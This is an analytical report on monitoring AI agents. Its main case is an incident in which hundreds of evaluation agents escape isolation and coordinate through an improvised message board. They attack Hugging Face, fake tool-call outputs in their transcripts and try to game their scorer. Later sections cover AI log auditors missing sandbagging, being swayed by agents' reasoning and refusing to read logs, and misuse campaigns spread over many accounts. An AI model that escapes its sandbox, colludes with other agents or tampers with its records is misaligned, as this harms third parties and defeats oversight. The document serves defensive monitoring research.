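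The evaluator also needs the right to publish the results. OpenAI received a 61-page report from the METR and Redwood exercise. The public got a short summary, from which OpenAI could remove anything it considered confidential or sensitive. METR endorses every finding in the summary but had no right to describe what OpenAI removed, so outsiders can't tell whether the unpublished pages would make OpenAI's coverage look better or worse. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review, though METR says the company redacted nothing. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood expect more transparency from future evaluations.

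## The Hugging Face incident: many agents acting together

The gap in OpenAI's monitoring of its cybersecurity evaluations had serious consequences in July 2026. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, on tens of thousands of agents at once. Each agent had to attack a practice program and retrieve a secret piece of data called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, without internet access. It had turned off the classifiers that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

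About 1,200 of the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher wrote it after six days at OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) appeared the same day, in August, along with a longer *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

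The incident began with tasks that may have been impossible to solve. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the board were among those 198. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to calculate the flags, but they expected a scoring program to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained by cheating. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how that program worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

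### Two months of warnings

Since May, agents had been leaving messages for one another in a shared store of software packages that OpenAI ran for them. The table combines the dates from the three reports.

| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes in the package store and reached the internet through it | An internal team saw an agent using the notes and the internet |
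| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | After a security alert, staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board, but let the test continue |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Staff found the takeover and rebuilt the store, which erased the board |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again at 00:06 and started a new board later that day | Nothing |
| 10 July, 09:41 | Shared 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the board | Nothing |
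| 11 July, 04:38 | Got secret data from a Hugging Face server | Nothing at OpenAI |
| 13 July | Lost access to Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out |
| 16–17 July | Continued to target OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Took control of an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert at 12:03 led staff to begin stopping the test at 17:37 |
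| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in |

The alert on 19 July came from a security tool that had picked up unusual use of access rights, more than eight days after the agents first took data from Hugging Face. No monitor that reads agents' reasoning was involved.

The earlier warnings failed for a different reason. In June, OpenAI had enough coverage and recall to detect the problem, but nobody responded in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several signs and failed to act on them. On-call staff knew that month that agents were using the package store as a message board, but advised that the test didn't have to stop. When the store failed a week later, the leaders of the response didn't know about the message board or didn't understand its significance, according to OpenAI's technical report.

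The agents built another board about two days after the first was erased. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents were using the first board, and it found that training had sometimes rewarded them for using such channels. That may be why the agents built the second board so quickly.

### What one transcript contained

A monitor reading almost any participant's transcript would have found plenty to report. One agent wrote in its chain of thought, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." METR found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, then joined because they expected it to help the group.

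Each transcript also contained the messages that the agent had read and written, so any one transcript showed that the agents were no longer isolated. OpenAI later ran preliminary tests of its auto-review model, which checks risky tool calls before they run, on some of the attack transcripts. The model flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run.

The transcripts were a less reliable record of what the agents had done. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it examined, in which an agent had faked a tool call so that the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. In one case, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could have missed subtler ones.

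OpenAI claims in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because METR was reading transcripts that OpenAI had supplied, though the two may have meant different logs. The agents made little effort to disguise their chain of thought, and they couldn't set up a fake without taking steps that the transcript recorded. A monitor that read both the chain of thought and the recorded steps could have noticed the preparations, even if it couldn't trust the output that followed.

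### What showed only across transcripts

A single transcript couldn't show how fast the group was growing. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files on the board concerned Hugging Face.

The attack grew out of findings that agents shared with each other. On the morning of 11 July, the agent that had posted the Hugging Face credentials the day before found a way to extract data from the company's servers. A second agent repeated the method and posted it, and hundreds of others stopped their own work to join the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part. The transcript of an agent that joined late might contain only the finished method, because the work of developing it was recorded in other agents' transcripts.

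The agents also divided the work. The agent that had started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger computing budget, and the newcomer began to assign jobs. METR estimates that the newcomer sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that began with the newcomer, sometimes through several other agents.

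Some of that work was useful only to the group. Recruiters persuaded agents that were nearly out of budget to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks. From its actions alone, such an agent might seem to have broken its test by accident. Other agents left behind small programs that sent information about the scoring process to the board after the agents had stopped, so their transcripts ended before the programs did anything.

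Some steps looked harmless. On the evening of 11 July, one agent read four files that other agents had put in a public dataset on Hugging Face. The files contained data from the servers those other agents had broken into, but the agent that read them never contacted those servers. In an environment where agents were allowed to use the internet, a monitor could easily have mistaken this for ordinary research.

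The agents could cooperate without running at the same time. On 19 July, agents in a separate run, using a different model, found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store. They used these to regain administrator access.

Even the investigators needed a broad set of records to understand the group. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, and they thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing, was a stage in a shared project. They learned that it was the name of the agent handing out the jobs only after OpenAI supplied about a thousand more transcripts. METR used roughly $400,000 of computing on the analysis.

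### Records that link agents

To find such a group, a developer needs records of several agents using the same thing. It can sort the logs by file, credential or outside address and list the agents that used each one. This is much less work than comparing every pair of transcripts, because the work grows with the number of log entries. Links through rarely used items are the most useful, since sharing something that nearly every agent uses, such as a popular software package, is very weak evidence that agents are cooperating.

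**Shared storage** was the clearest link between the agents in July. OpenAI found most of the participants with a simple text search for the board's location, which returned 1,196 transcripts. To check how complete the collection was, METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the command that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. METR could check this because each message was recorded both in the shared storage and in the sender's transcript.

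Running that search on 8 July would have required knowing about the board, but the contents of the store would have looked strange to anyone who examined them. By 20 July, the part of the store that held the board contained about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million of these belonged to the board, and METR's first inspection suggested that fewer than 5% of the rest came from ordinary use. The base-rate problem is much milder here than in ordinary traffic, because agents that OpenAI meant to isolate had no legitimate reason to write to one another.

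**Credentials** can also link agents, unless every agent has the same ones. Before the July rebuild, OpenAI gave many research agents the same credential for the package store, so its use didn't show which agents were working together. The leaked Hugging Face credentials were more useful for this, and they also connected the two companies' investigations. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

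**Network traffic** shows repeated contact with the same machine. Agents sent traffic through a computer rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and they kept files in one account at another service from 9 to 13 July. The servers they controlled at Hugging Face checked a public dataset for new instructions every five seconds, a pattern that is easy to spot in a log. Network logs are also harder for an agent to fake than its own transcript, unless it has taken over the machines that keep them.

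A message between two isolated agents is much stronger evidence that they are acting together than similar behaviour is (in the terms of the Neyman-Pearson lemma, it has a far higher likelihood ratio). Copies of the same model with similar tasks will often do the same thing without communicating, so a monitor that flagged agents for acting alike would raise many false alarms. For example, several agents on the board began to set up personal mailboxes. METR believes that two of them came up with the idea independently, about five hours apart.

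A developer also has to monitor more than one channel. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unauthorised messages that agents sent through the package store. But some agents exchanged files through outside services, and monitoring the store wouldn't have detected those exchanges.

### OpenAI's replay

OpenAI's misalignment monitors weren't running during the evaluation, but the company has since replayed the recorded activity through its current four-layer system. Diario TI reports that the system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their closed environment, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI had said the warning would have come "more than a day" ahead.

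It is unclear which escape the replay counted as the first. OpenAI's technical report dates the agents' return to the internet to 00:06 on 8 July and the first theft of data from Hugging Face to 04:38 on 11 July. An alert half an hour after that return would have given about 76 hours of warning, but the figure given for the replay is more than 30. The replay figures fit better with the evening of 9 July, when, according to the technical report, an agent got around OpenAI's network controls. Either the replay started from this later escape, or the monitors did not flag the earlier one.

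If the later date is right, the alert would have arrived on a Thursday afternoon in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. Under the company's current paging rule for evaluations, someone would have received that alert, but an alert sent when the breach began, late on Friday evening, would have reached nobody.

The replay is encouraging, but its conditions favoured the monitor. OpenAI ran it already knowing what the agents had done, and no outside check has been published. OpenAI also says that during its investigation it had improved the monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour in the incident. The published figures cover only this case, so they don't show how many false alarms the same settings would raise. That matters a lot for ExploitGym, where hacking is the assigned task.

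### Would watching each agent have been enough?

For this incident, it probably would have been. The agents described their plans openly, and leaving a closed network is a serious violation that shows in one agent's activity. The size of the group made detection easier still. Suppose a monitor recognised only 1% of the participants. If its errors were independent, the chance that it missed all 700 attackers would be

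$$0.99^{700} \approx 0.0009,$$

or less than one in 1,000. Even a monitor that read a random 0.2% of transcripts, as Anthropic's does for some traffic, would have had about a 75% chance of reading at least one attacker's. The errors wouldn't really be independent, because most of the agents were copies of one model and a blind spot for one could be a blind spot for all. But with so many agents writing so openly, a working monitor would have had to be very poor to miss every one.

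Those odds apply only once the attack has grown large. When 53 agents had posted on the board, a 0.2% sample had about a 10% chance of including one of them. OpenAI could have done better by choosing which runs to read. It could have known before the test which 198 tasks no model had solved, and its figures imply that each of these was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as any task outside that group. If runs were spread evenly over the tasks, reading the runs on those 198 first would have covered most of the activity on the board with about a fifth of the effort of reading every run.

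The lack of coverage is therefore the most direct explanation for the failure in July, but it doesn't explain why staff let the test continue in June, when they knew about the board. They may have treated it as a technical fault in one evaluation. A count of the agents involved, with examples of what they were sharing, would have made the danger much harder to dismiss.

Responders should also act differently when they know that agents are working as a group. In July, stopping only the agent that a monitor had flagged would have achieved little, because the notes, credentials and methods were on the board and other agents could carry on with them. Responders could have interrupted the whole group only by closing the shared channel or stopping the test. They also had to keep agents from opening another channel, which the rebuild of 6 July had failed to prevent.

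Messages from other agents can mislead a monitor that judges transcripts one at a time. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to review an agent that had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. One of the reviewing agents considered the submission less worrying because the agent that made it had approval from the board. But that approval came from other agents that had no authority to give it. A monitor with a record of who was allowed to direct whom could have discounted the approval.

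The case for monitoring groups is stronger when agents cooperate in less obvious ways. If the agents had stayed inside the closed network and only traded answers, no escape would have set off an alarm, and each transcript might have shown little more than an agent reading a file and then solving its task. The replay doesn't test this scenario because it included an escape, which gave the monitors something obvious to catch.

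OpenAI has some evidence that it can find such contact when agents write about it. It looked for unauthorised communication in the chain of thought from a training run that had contributed to the research model. The overall rate stayed about level during the run, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Monitoring individual agents could therefore have revealed this increase before the July test. But if agents stopped mentioning their contacts, OpenAI would have to rely mainly on storage and network logs.

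Banning all contact between agents wouldn't be practical either, because OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents through an official tool. OpenAI thinks the improvised boards grew out of that training. A group monitor needs a list of which agents may communicate and through which channel, so it can treat any other contact as suspicious. OpenAI's technical report includes unauthorised coordination between agents or between runs among the signals that the company will escalate under its new response plan.

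OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to reach agents they should be isolated from. These exercises can reveal a hidden channel before agents in a real test find it. They would also be a good way to measure group monitoring if OpenAI recorded how often its monitors detected the contact and how many of the participating agents they identified.

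## Having AI read agent logs after the fact

METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI to make sense of about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the message board. More than a million of those entries were fragments of about 5,900 files that the agents had split up to post. If the average transcript was five million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 250 hours to read each one and about 160 working years to read them all.

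The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. METR put the cost of the model use at roughly $400,000, or about $300 a transcript, but OpenAI provided it free. OpenAI first limited them to 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million and finally 400 million. At five million tokens a transcript, one pass over the whole set would take nearly three hours at the lowest limit and 16 minutes at the highest.

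They made twelve such passes, which METR calls sweeps. In each, Sol searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people or tampering with records. It listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another Sol agent then read the top-rated entries and some random ones, went back to the transcripts for context, and wrote up what it found.

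This produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators didn't have time to read much of the output from three of the twelve sweeps, including the one on how agents evaded security checks. With faster models, reading the reports had replaced reading the transcripts as the bottleneck.

Reading at this depth is far too expensive for routine monitoring. A developer with 10 million transcripts of this length a day would pay about $3 billion a day.

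OpenAI's later search of its own records is much larger. Since 23 September, the company has disclosed that its agents gained unauthorised access to several organisations' websites, including Australian and American government sites. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is now searching 50 petabytes of data, partly with AI, to establish the extent of the breaches, at more than $500,000 a day. One day of this costs more than METR's whole investigation. But if a token takes about four bytes to store, METR's transcripts came to roughly 26 gigabytes, and OpenAI has about two million times as much data. At METR's cost per byte, OpenAI's search would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Much of the data may not be text, but OpenAI must still be filtering out nearly all of it with cheaper methods. Its findings will depend on what it uses those methods to look for, as Anthropic's did when it searched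 for signs of internet access.

After discovering the eleven-month gap in its biological weapons classifiers, Anthropic also had Claude Sonnet 5 read all 133 million affected conversations, according to *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), a Russian technology news report. Sonnet flagged 1,197, or about one in 111,000. Anthropic read 62 closely and found no clear malicious use. This left very few conversations for reviewers to check, but the counts don't show how many harmful ones Sonnet missed.

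### Checking the AI readers

METR called its AI readers "often-unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

The investigators read many of the board's messages and parts of many transcripts themselves, but the AI readers had chosen most of those parts. Checking only passages the AI readers chose can expose false claims about them but can't reveal important passages the AI readers skipped, so the investigators also read some passages at random.

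Tracing messages to their authors gave a better measure of how much was missing from the transcripts. When the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, they took a random sample of 100 messages. Of the 15 that concerned Hugging Face, an AI reader traced three to their authors. OpenAI later searched more carefully and traced six, so the reader had missed at least half of those that could be traced. Even so, the exercise showed that most of the attack lay outside the transcripts METR had. OpenAI then supplied a fuller set, in which a reader found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and a likely author for six others.

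The investigators could also check the times of events. The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so a program estimated it from moments when an agent had seen a clock. To test these estimates, the investigators hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and compared each with the program's estimate. The median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

These checks worked because there was a record to compare against, but no record exists of what an agent intended. METR's estimates of how many agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts ranged from 20% to about 50%, depending on how strictly the reader interpreted the question and whether other ways of fooling the scorer counted. An early sweep for deception missed the faked tool calls. The investigators found them in follow-up work and added a sweep for tampering, but it missed the faking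 by the agent that had started the board.

The AI readers also tended to believe the agents. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist and one of the investigators, described the AI analysis as "very credulous" in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. METR thinks a competent person with similar instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the readers' errors.

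Deliberate deception by a reader would be harder to catch than credulity. Sol was one of the models that had joined the attack. METR didn't see it lie in its analysis but wasn't confident of noticing if it had. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time but expects that to change. Greenblatt added in a post about the investigation that the readers were about as capable as the agents whose logs they read. The investigators therefore couldn't assume that a reader would see through a clever agent.

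### A test with known answers

Unlike the Hugging Face transcripts, the logs used in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) came with labels to check the auditors' verdicts against. The main dataset, MALT, contains logs of AI agents working on METR's tests. In 2025, METR's human reviewers labelled some of these logs for misbehaviour. Hall and Thompson repeated METR's experiment with two of the original auditors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also added logs of risky behaviour by agents working for real users.

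The study covered reward hacking, in which an agent games the score instead of doing the task, and sandbagging, in which it deliberately underperforms. In one log, OpenAI's o3 model had to write a program for a coding contest. It noticed that it shared a software library with the grader and rewrote the scoring function so that its program would always pass, which every auditor caught.

At a false positive rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught about 98% of the reward hacking and 71% to 81% of the sandbagging, according to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*.

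The sandbagging result deserves less confidence. Researchers produced most of those logs by telling models to sabotage a task, then editing the instruction out of the models' reasoning. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test. One team trained five models, some of them to underperform under certain conditions, and another team couldn't reliably identify which ones, even with access to the models' internals. Some models imitated a weaker model well enough to defeat every method that relied on behaviour alone. An auditor that catches 80% of the sandbagging in MALT could do much worse against models like these.

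OpenTools also reports about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. With 98% recall and a 5% false positive rate, that ratio would arise if about 3.3% of the logs contained misbehaviour. The table shows how the same auditor would perform where misbehaviour is rarer.

| Share of logs with misbehaviour | False alarms per real catch | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 1.5 | 40% |
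| 1% | 5 | 17% |
| 0.1% | 51 | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 510 | 0.2% |
| 0.001% | 5,100 | 0.02% |

If each flag takes five minutes to review, a reviewer would spend about seven and a half minutes on false alarms for each real case caught in the top row, and more than 400 hours in the bottom row. Hall and Thompson concluded that the models they tested weren't a feasible way to catch nearly every case, but were extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is.

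The estimate corrects for the auditor's errors. If the auditor flags a share $q$ of all logs, with recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the share that contains misbehaviour is

$$b = \frac{q-f}{r-f}.$$

If this auditor flags 8.1% of the logs, then about 3.3% of all the logs contain misbehaviour. But the correction needs an accurate false positive rate. Suppose the developer believes the rate is 5% when it is really 5.2%. If 3.3% of logs contain misbehaviour, the developer's estimate is 3.5%, which hardly matters. If only 0.1% do, the estimate is 0.3%, three times too high. The method therefore works for common faults but not for the rare ones that worry developers most.

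Hall and Thompson tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 as auditors, and both refused to label the logs. They suspect a different prompt would have worked, but they wanted to stay close to METR's original. METR had a similar problem at OpenAI, where classifiers meant to stop hacking interfered with reading about it until OpenAI let the investigators use Sol without the classifiers. Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control* describes an AI that was supposed to summarise Claude Mythos' reasoning during an attack but apparently refused because of what the reasoning contained. Refusals are probably most common on the logs that most need reading, so when a model refuses, the developer should treat the log as unread and send it to another reader.

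### When the agent's reasoning misleads the reader

More evidence can make a real monitor worse, although a perfect reader would ignore whatever didn't help. For example, in METR's finding about Claude Mythos 5, which Diario TI reported, the monitor flagged about 1% of actions with the chain of thought and about 50% without it.

The likely explanation is that the monitor accepted a justification in the agent's reasoning. Logging in to a stranger's server looks bad on its own, but it looks routine if the agent has just written that the server is part of a simulation and the monitor believes this. The agent may have convinced itself that this is true. In the attack that Obsolete describes, Mythos went back and forth about whether it was in a simulation while it attacked a real software project. A monitor could have found support for either view in Mythos's reasoning.

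The 50% figure is the share of actions the monitor flagged without the reasoning, and many steps in an attack are harmless in themselves. A monitor that flagged half of all actions, harmless or not, would also have scored 50% and would be useless on ordinary work, so the figure isn't evidence that the monitor was good. A developer would need both versions' false positive rates on harmless runs to know which was better.

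Reading an agent's reasoning usually helps a monitor, as OpenAI found in its work on monitorability. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an experiment in which models could use clues to reach an answer. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the chain of thought almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to tell that the model had used it.

The two METR findings are compatible because the monitors had different tasks. In the 2025 experiment, the monitor had to establish a fact, and the agent's reasoning revealed it. In the Mythos incident, the monitor had to judge whether an action was acceptable, and the agent's reasoning probably included arguments that it was. Hiding the reasoning from monitors would keep such arguments from swaying them, but they would miss harm that the actions don't reveal. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make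 bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail in those cases, where the reasoning is the main clue.

A developer could instead have the monitor judge the actions before it sees the agent's reasoning, and again after. If the monitor became much less suspicious, the agent's explanation would be the reason, and a stronger reader could check whether that explanation was true. Judging twice costs less than double what judging once with the reasoning does, because the first judgement leaves the reasoning out. The checks would still add work, since many suspicious actions have honest explanations.

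### Cutting the load on reviewers

**A second reader** can check flags before a person sees them. If it dismisses 90% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real catches, the 3,000 false alarms fall to 300 and the 2,000 catches to 1,900, which raises precision from 40% to 86%. Where only 0.1% of logs contain misbehaviour, the same second reader raises precision from 1.9% to about 16%. But a second reader may be as easily misled as the first. When METR had another agent review the malicious change to Hugging Face's code, that agent was more lenient than the original reader, whose account was already misleading.

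**Grouping duplicate alerts** saves more time when many flags have the same cause. At five minutes each, 5,000 flags take more than 400 hours to review. If they fall into 200 groups and a reviewer reads three from each, the work takes 50 hours. Of the 1,197 conversations that Sonnet flagged, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, so sorting by source alone would have put most of them in one group. Reviewers may miss a serious case in a large group of harmless ones. They can reduce this risk by choosing some examples at random and reading the highest-rated flags individually.

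**Quoted evidence** makes each flag quicker to check. The AI reader must quote the lines that support its claim and give their location, and a simple program confirms that they exist. This stops the reader from inventing a quotation, but not from leaving out the worst line or describing it too kindly. Quotations are most useful when several layers of summary separate the transcript from the reviewer, because they can pass through each layer unchanged. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* worried that sympathetic models would soften the account at each layer. If each of three layers preserved 90% of the serious warning signs, only about 73% would reach the reviewer.

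People still need to read some of the original text. Anthropic tested its pre-release audit on three models built to commit sabotage, and the automated auditor's report identified only one. A person caught the other two by reading some of the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour.

**An auditor from a different developer** is less likely to share the agent's blind spots and has less reason to favor it. Several commenters on LessWrong asked why METR hadn't used Claude or an open model. One obstacle is that OpenAI would have to send its most sensitive transcripts to a competitor. An open model running on OpenAI's own machines would avoid this but might be worse at reading the transcripts. Hall and Thompson have only begun to study whether models judge other models from the same company more leniently, so the size of the benefit is unknown. For now, the cheapest test would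 be to give an auditor from each developer the same few hundred transcripts and have people read the ones on which the auditors disagree.

**Ordinary network logs** contain no arguments that could persuade a reader, and they are hard to tamper with. They show where to look, but not why an agent made a connection, and they don't help with sabotage inside a closed machine. Market Business News' *AI agent audits depend on records the agent cannot erase* describes an economic model by Joshua Gans and Richard Holden that shows why resistance to tampering matters. In their model, occasional random audits can deter violations if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent doesn't know in advance which actions the developer will check, and the penalty is large enough. More frequent audits deter some violations but give the remaining violators more reason to hide theirs, so a fall in detected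 violations could mean better behaviour or better concealment. The result is theoretical, and nobody has tested whether deployed agents respond to audits this way.

Simple rules applied to these logs can also determine which transcripts an expensive model reads. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that a system should treat it as a warning sign when an agent is refused access and then tries another route, as an OpenAI agent did on the Australian Medicare website. A short program can find most such sequences at almost no cost. Many will be harmless retries, so the program works better as a first filter than as an alarm.

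## Misuse campaigns spread over many accounts

A developer monitoring its own agents knows which tests and machines they belong to, but it knows much less about its customers. One person can open hundreds of accounts under invented names, and a single conversation rarely shows which other accounts that person controls. Anthropic has described two campaigns in which groups used its Claude models this way, and nearly all public information about the campaigns comes from the company.

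### Espionage in small tasks

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group that was using Claude to break into organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) labels the group GTG-1002 and attributes it to the Chinese state. The group attacked about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

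The group's software divided each attack into technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Real security firms do similar work with the same tools, so a monitor reading one session would have had little besides the customer's word to judge whether the customer had permission.

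The group's own software held the plan that connected the tasks, tracked each attack and combined results from many sessions. Only the combined activity showed that one group was working on about 30 unrelated targets in several countries. A security firm would be unlikely to have permission to test all of them at once. At its peak, the group made thousands of requests, at several a second. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in for a few minutes at a time to approve the next stage.

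Anthropic says that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, but that the cover story had worked for long enough for the attackers to launch the campaign. It hasn't published the start date, so outsiders can't tell how long detection took. It also hasn't published how many accounts were involved or which signals linked them. After detecting the attack, Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them, and warning victims and the authorities. It then improved its cyberattack classifiers and began working on ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier and investigate distributed ones better.

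### Copying Claude through false accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities by distillation, which means training their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed, a technology news site, reported the accusation. Anthropic competes with these companies and used the case to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Its post doesn't include the account records, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

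In one campaign to copy Claude's abilities, a typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with data and clear reasoning, as many honest customers might. Anthropic recognised the campaign because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variants of such prompts tens of thousands of times, all targeting the same narrow ability. The accounts averaged only about 690 exchanges each, which a programmer using a coding agent could easily match, so a per-account usage limit would have had to be strict to stop the copying.

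Anthropic used several signals to join the accounts and trace them to a company. Most of them also have innocent explanations.

| Signal | What Anthropic reported | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic | Colleagues work the same hours |
| Payment | DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods | An employer pays for its staff |
| Network address | Addresses were correlated across accounts | An office or school has one address |
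| Repeated wording | Hundreds of accounts sent variants of one prompt | Staff share a template |
| Request metadata | Details matched public profiles of senior Moonshot staff | The person uses Claude for ordinary work |

Other companies that had seen the same activity on their own platforms confirmed some of the attributions. Moonshot made its accounts harder to link to one another by using several types of account and several routes to Claude.

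Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic gave no start date for any of the three campaigns, so the time to detection is unknown here too. It responded with classifiers that detect distillation, tools for finding coordinated accounts, and stricter checks on the educational, start-up and security research accounts that fraudsters had exploited most. It also shared technical signals with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

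The copying continued on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, peaking at nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to an organisation and act against the whole network, rather than banning them one at a time.

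If investigators map a network before banning its accounts, the activity continues in the meantime. At Alibaba's peak rate, up to 30 million more exchanges would have taken place during an investigation as long as the one into GTG-1002. The delay may be worth accepting if early bans would only show the operators which accounts to replace. In an espionage campaign, though, each extra day could allow another break-in, which is a good reason to ban accounts as soon as investigators find them.

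### Clio

Anthropic had a way to look for patterns across accounts before either campaign became public. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that groups large numbers of conversations by topic, without anyone specifying in advance what to look for.

First, a language model writes a short summary of each conversation, leaving out private details. An embedding model then converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. Next, an algorithm called k-means sorts the embeddings into a chosen number of clusters. It starts with a provisional centre for each cluster, assigns every embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. Each round reduces, or at least doesn't increase, the total

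$$\sum_i \lVert e_i - \mu_{c(i)} \rVert^2,$$

where $e_i$ is the embedding of conversation $i$ and $\mu_{c(i)}$ is the centre of its cluster. Finally, a language model reads a sample from each cluster and writes a title and description.

In a test on about 19,500 synthetic conversations, Clio recovered the correct broad category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so running Clio on all 10 million daily conversations in the earlier example would cost about $4,900 a day.

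Clio found three kinds of coordinated abuse. In one, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic, though no single conversation broke Anthropic's rules. In another, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to obtain sexual role-play. Clio also flagged heavy traffic from several accounts whose owners turned out to be reselling access to Claude. Some of these groups varied their text enough to defeat a simple search for matching words, but Clio still grouped their conversations by meaning.

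When Anthropic uses Clio for general research, it discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any cluster whose description contains private information. Safety investigators switch off both protections, because a small group of accounts may be what they are looking for. They can also trace a cluster back to its accounts. To protect privacy, Anthropic instead lets only a few authorised staff see the results, and they read cluster descriptions before opening any conversations. If 100,000 conversations formed 1,000 clusters and five looked suspicious, staff could read 20 conversations from each of the five and leave the other 99,900 unopened.

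This method suits investigation much better than blocking. Clio needs a batch of conversations before it can form clusters, so a weekly run could leave a new campaign unnoticed for a week. A system that grouped conversations as they arrived would shorten the wait. A cluster also shows only that conversations are alike. If 90% of a cluster of 10,000 conversations came from a campaign, an automatic ban would also hit the people behind the other 1,000. An investigator can look for further evidence before banning anyone, and Anthropic said in 2024 that it took no automatic action based on clusters alone. Clio also can't find a single extreme case, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

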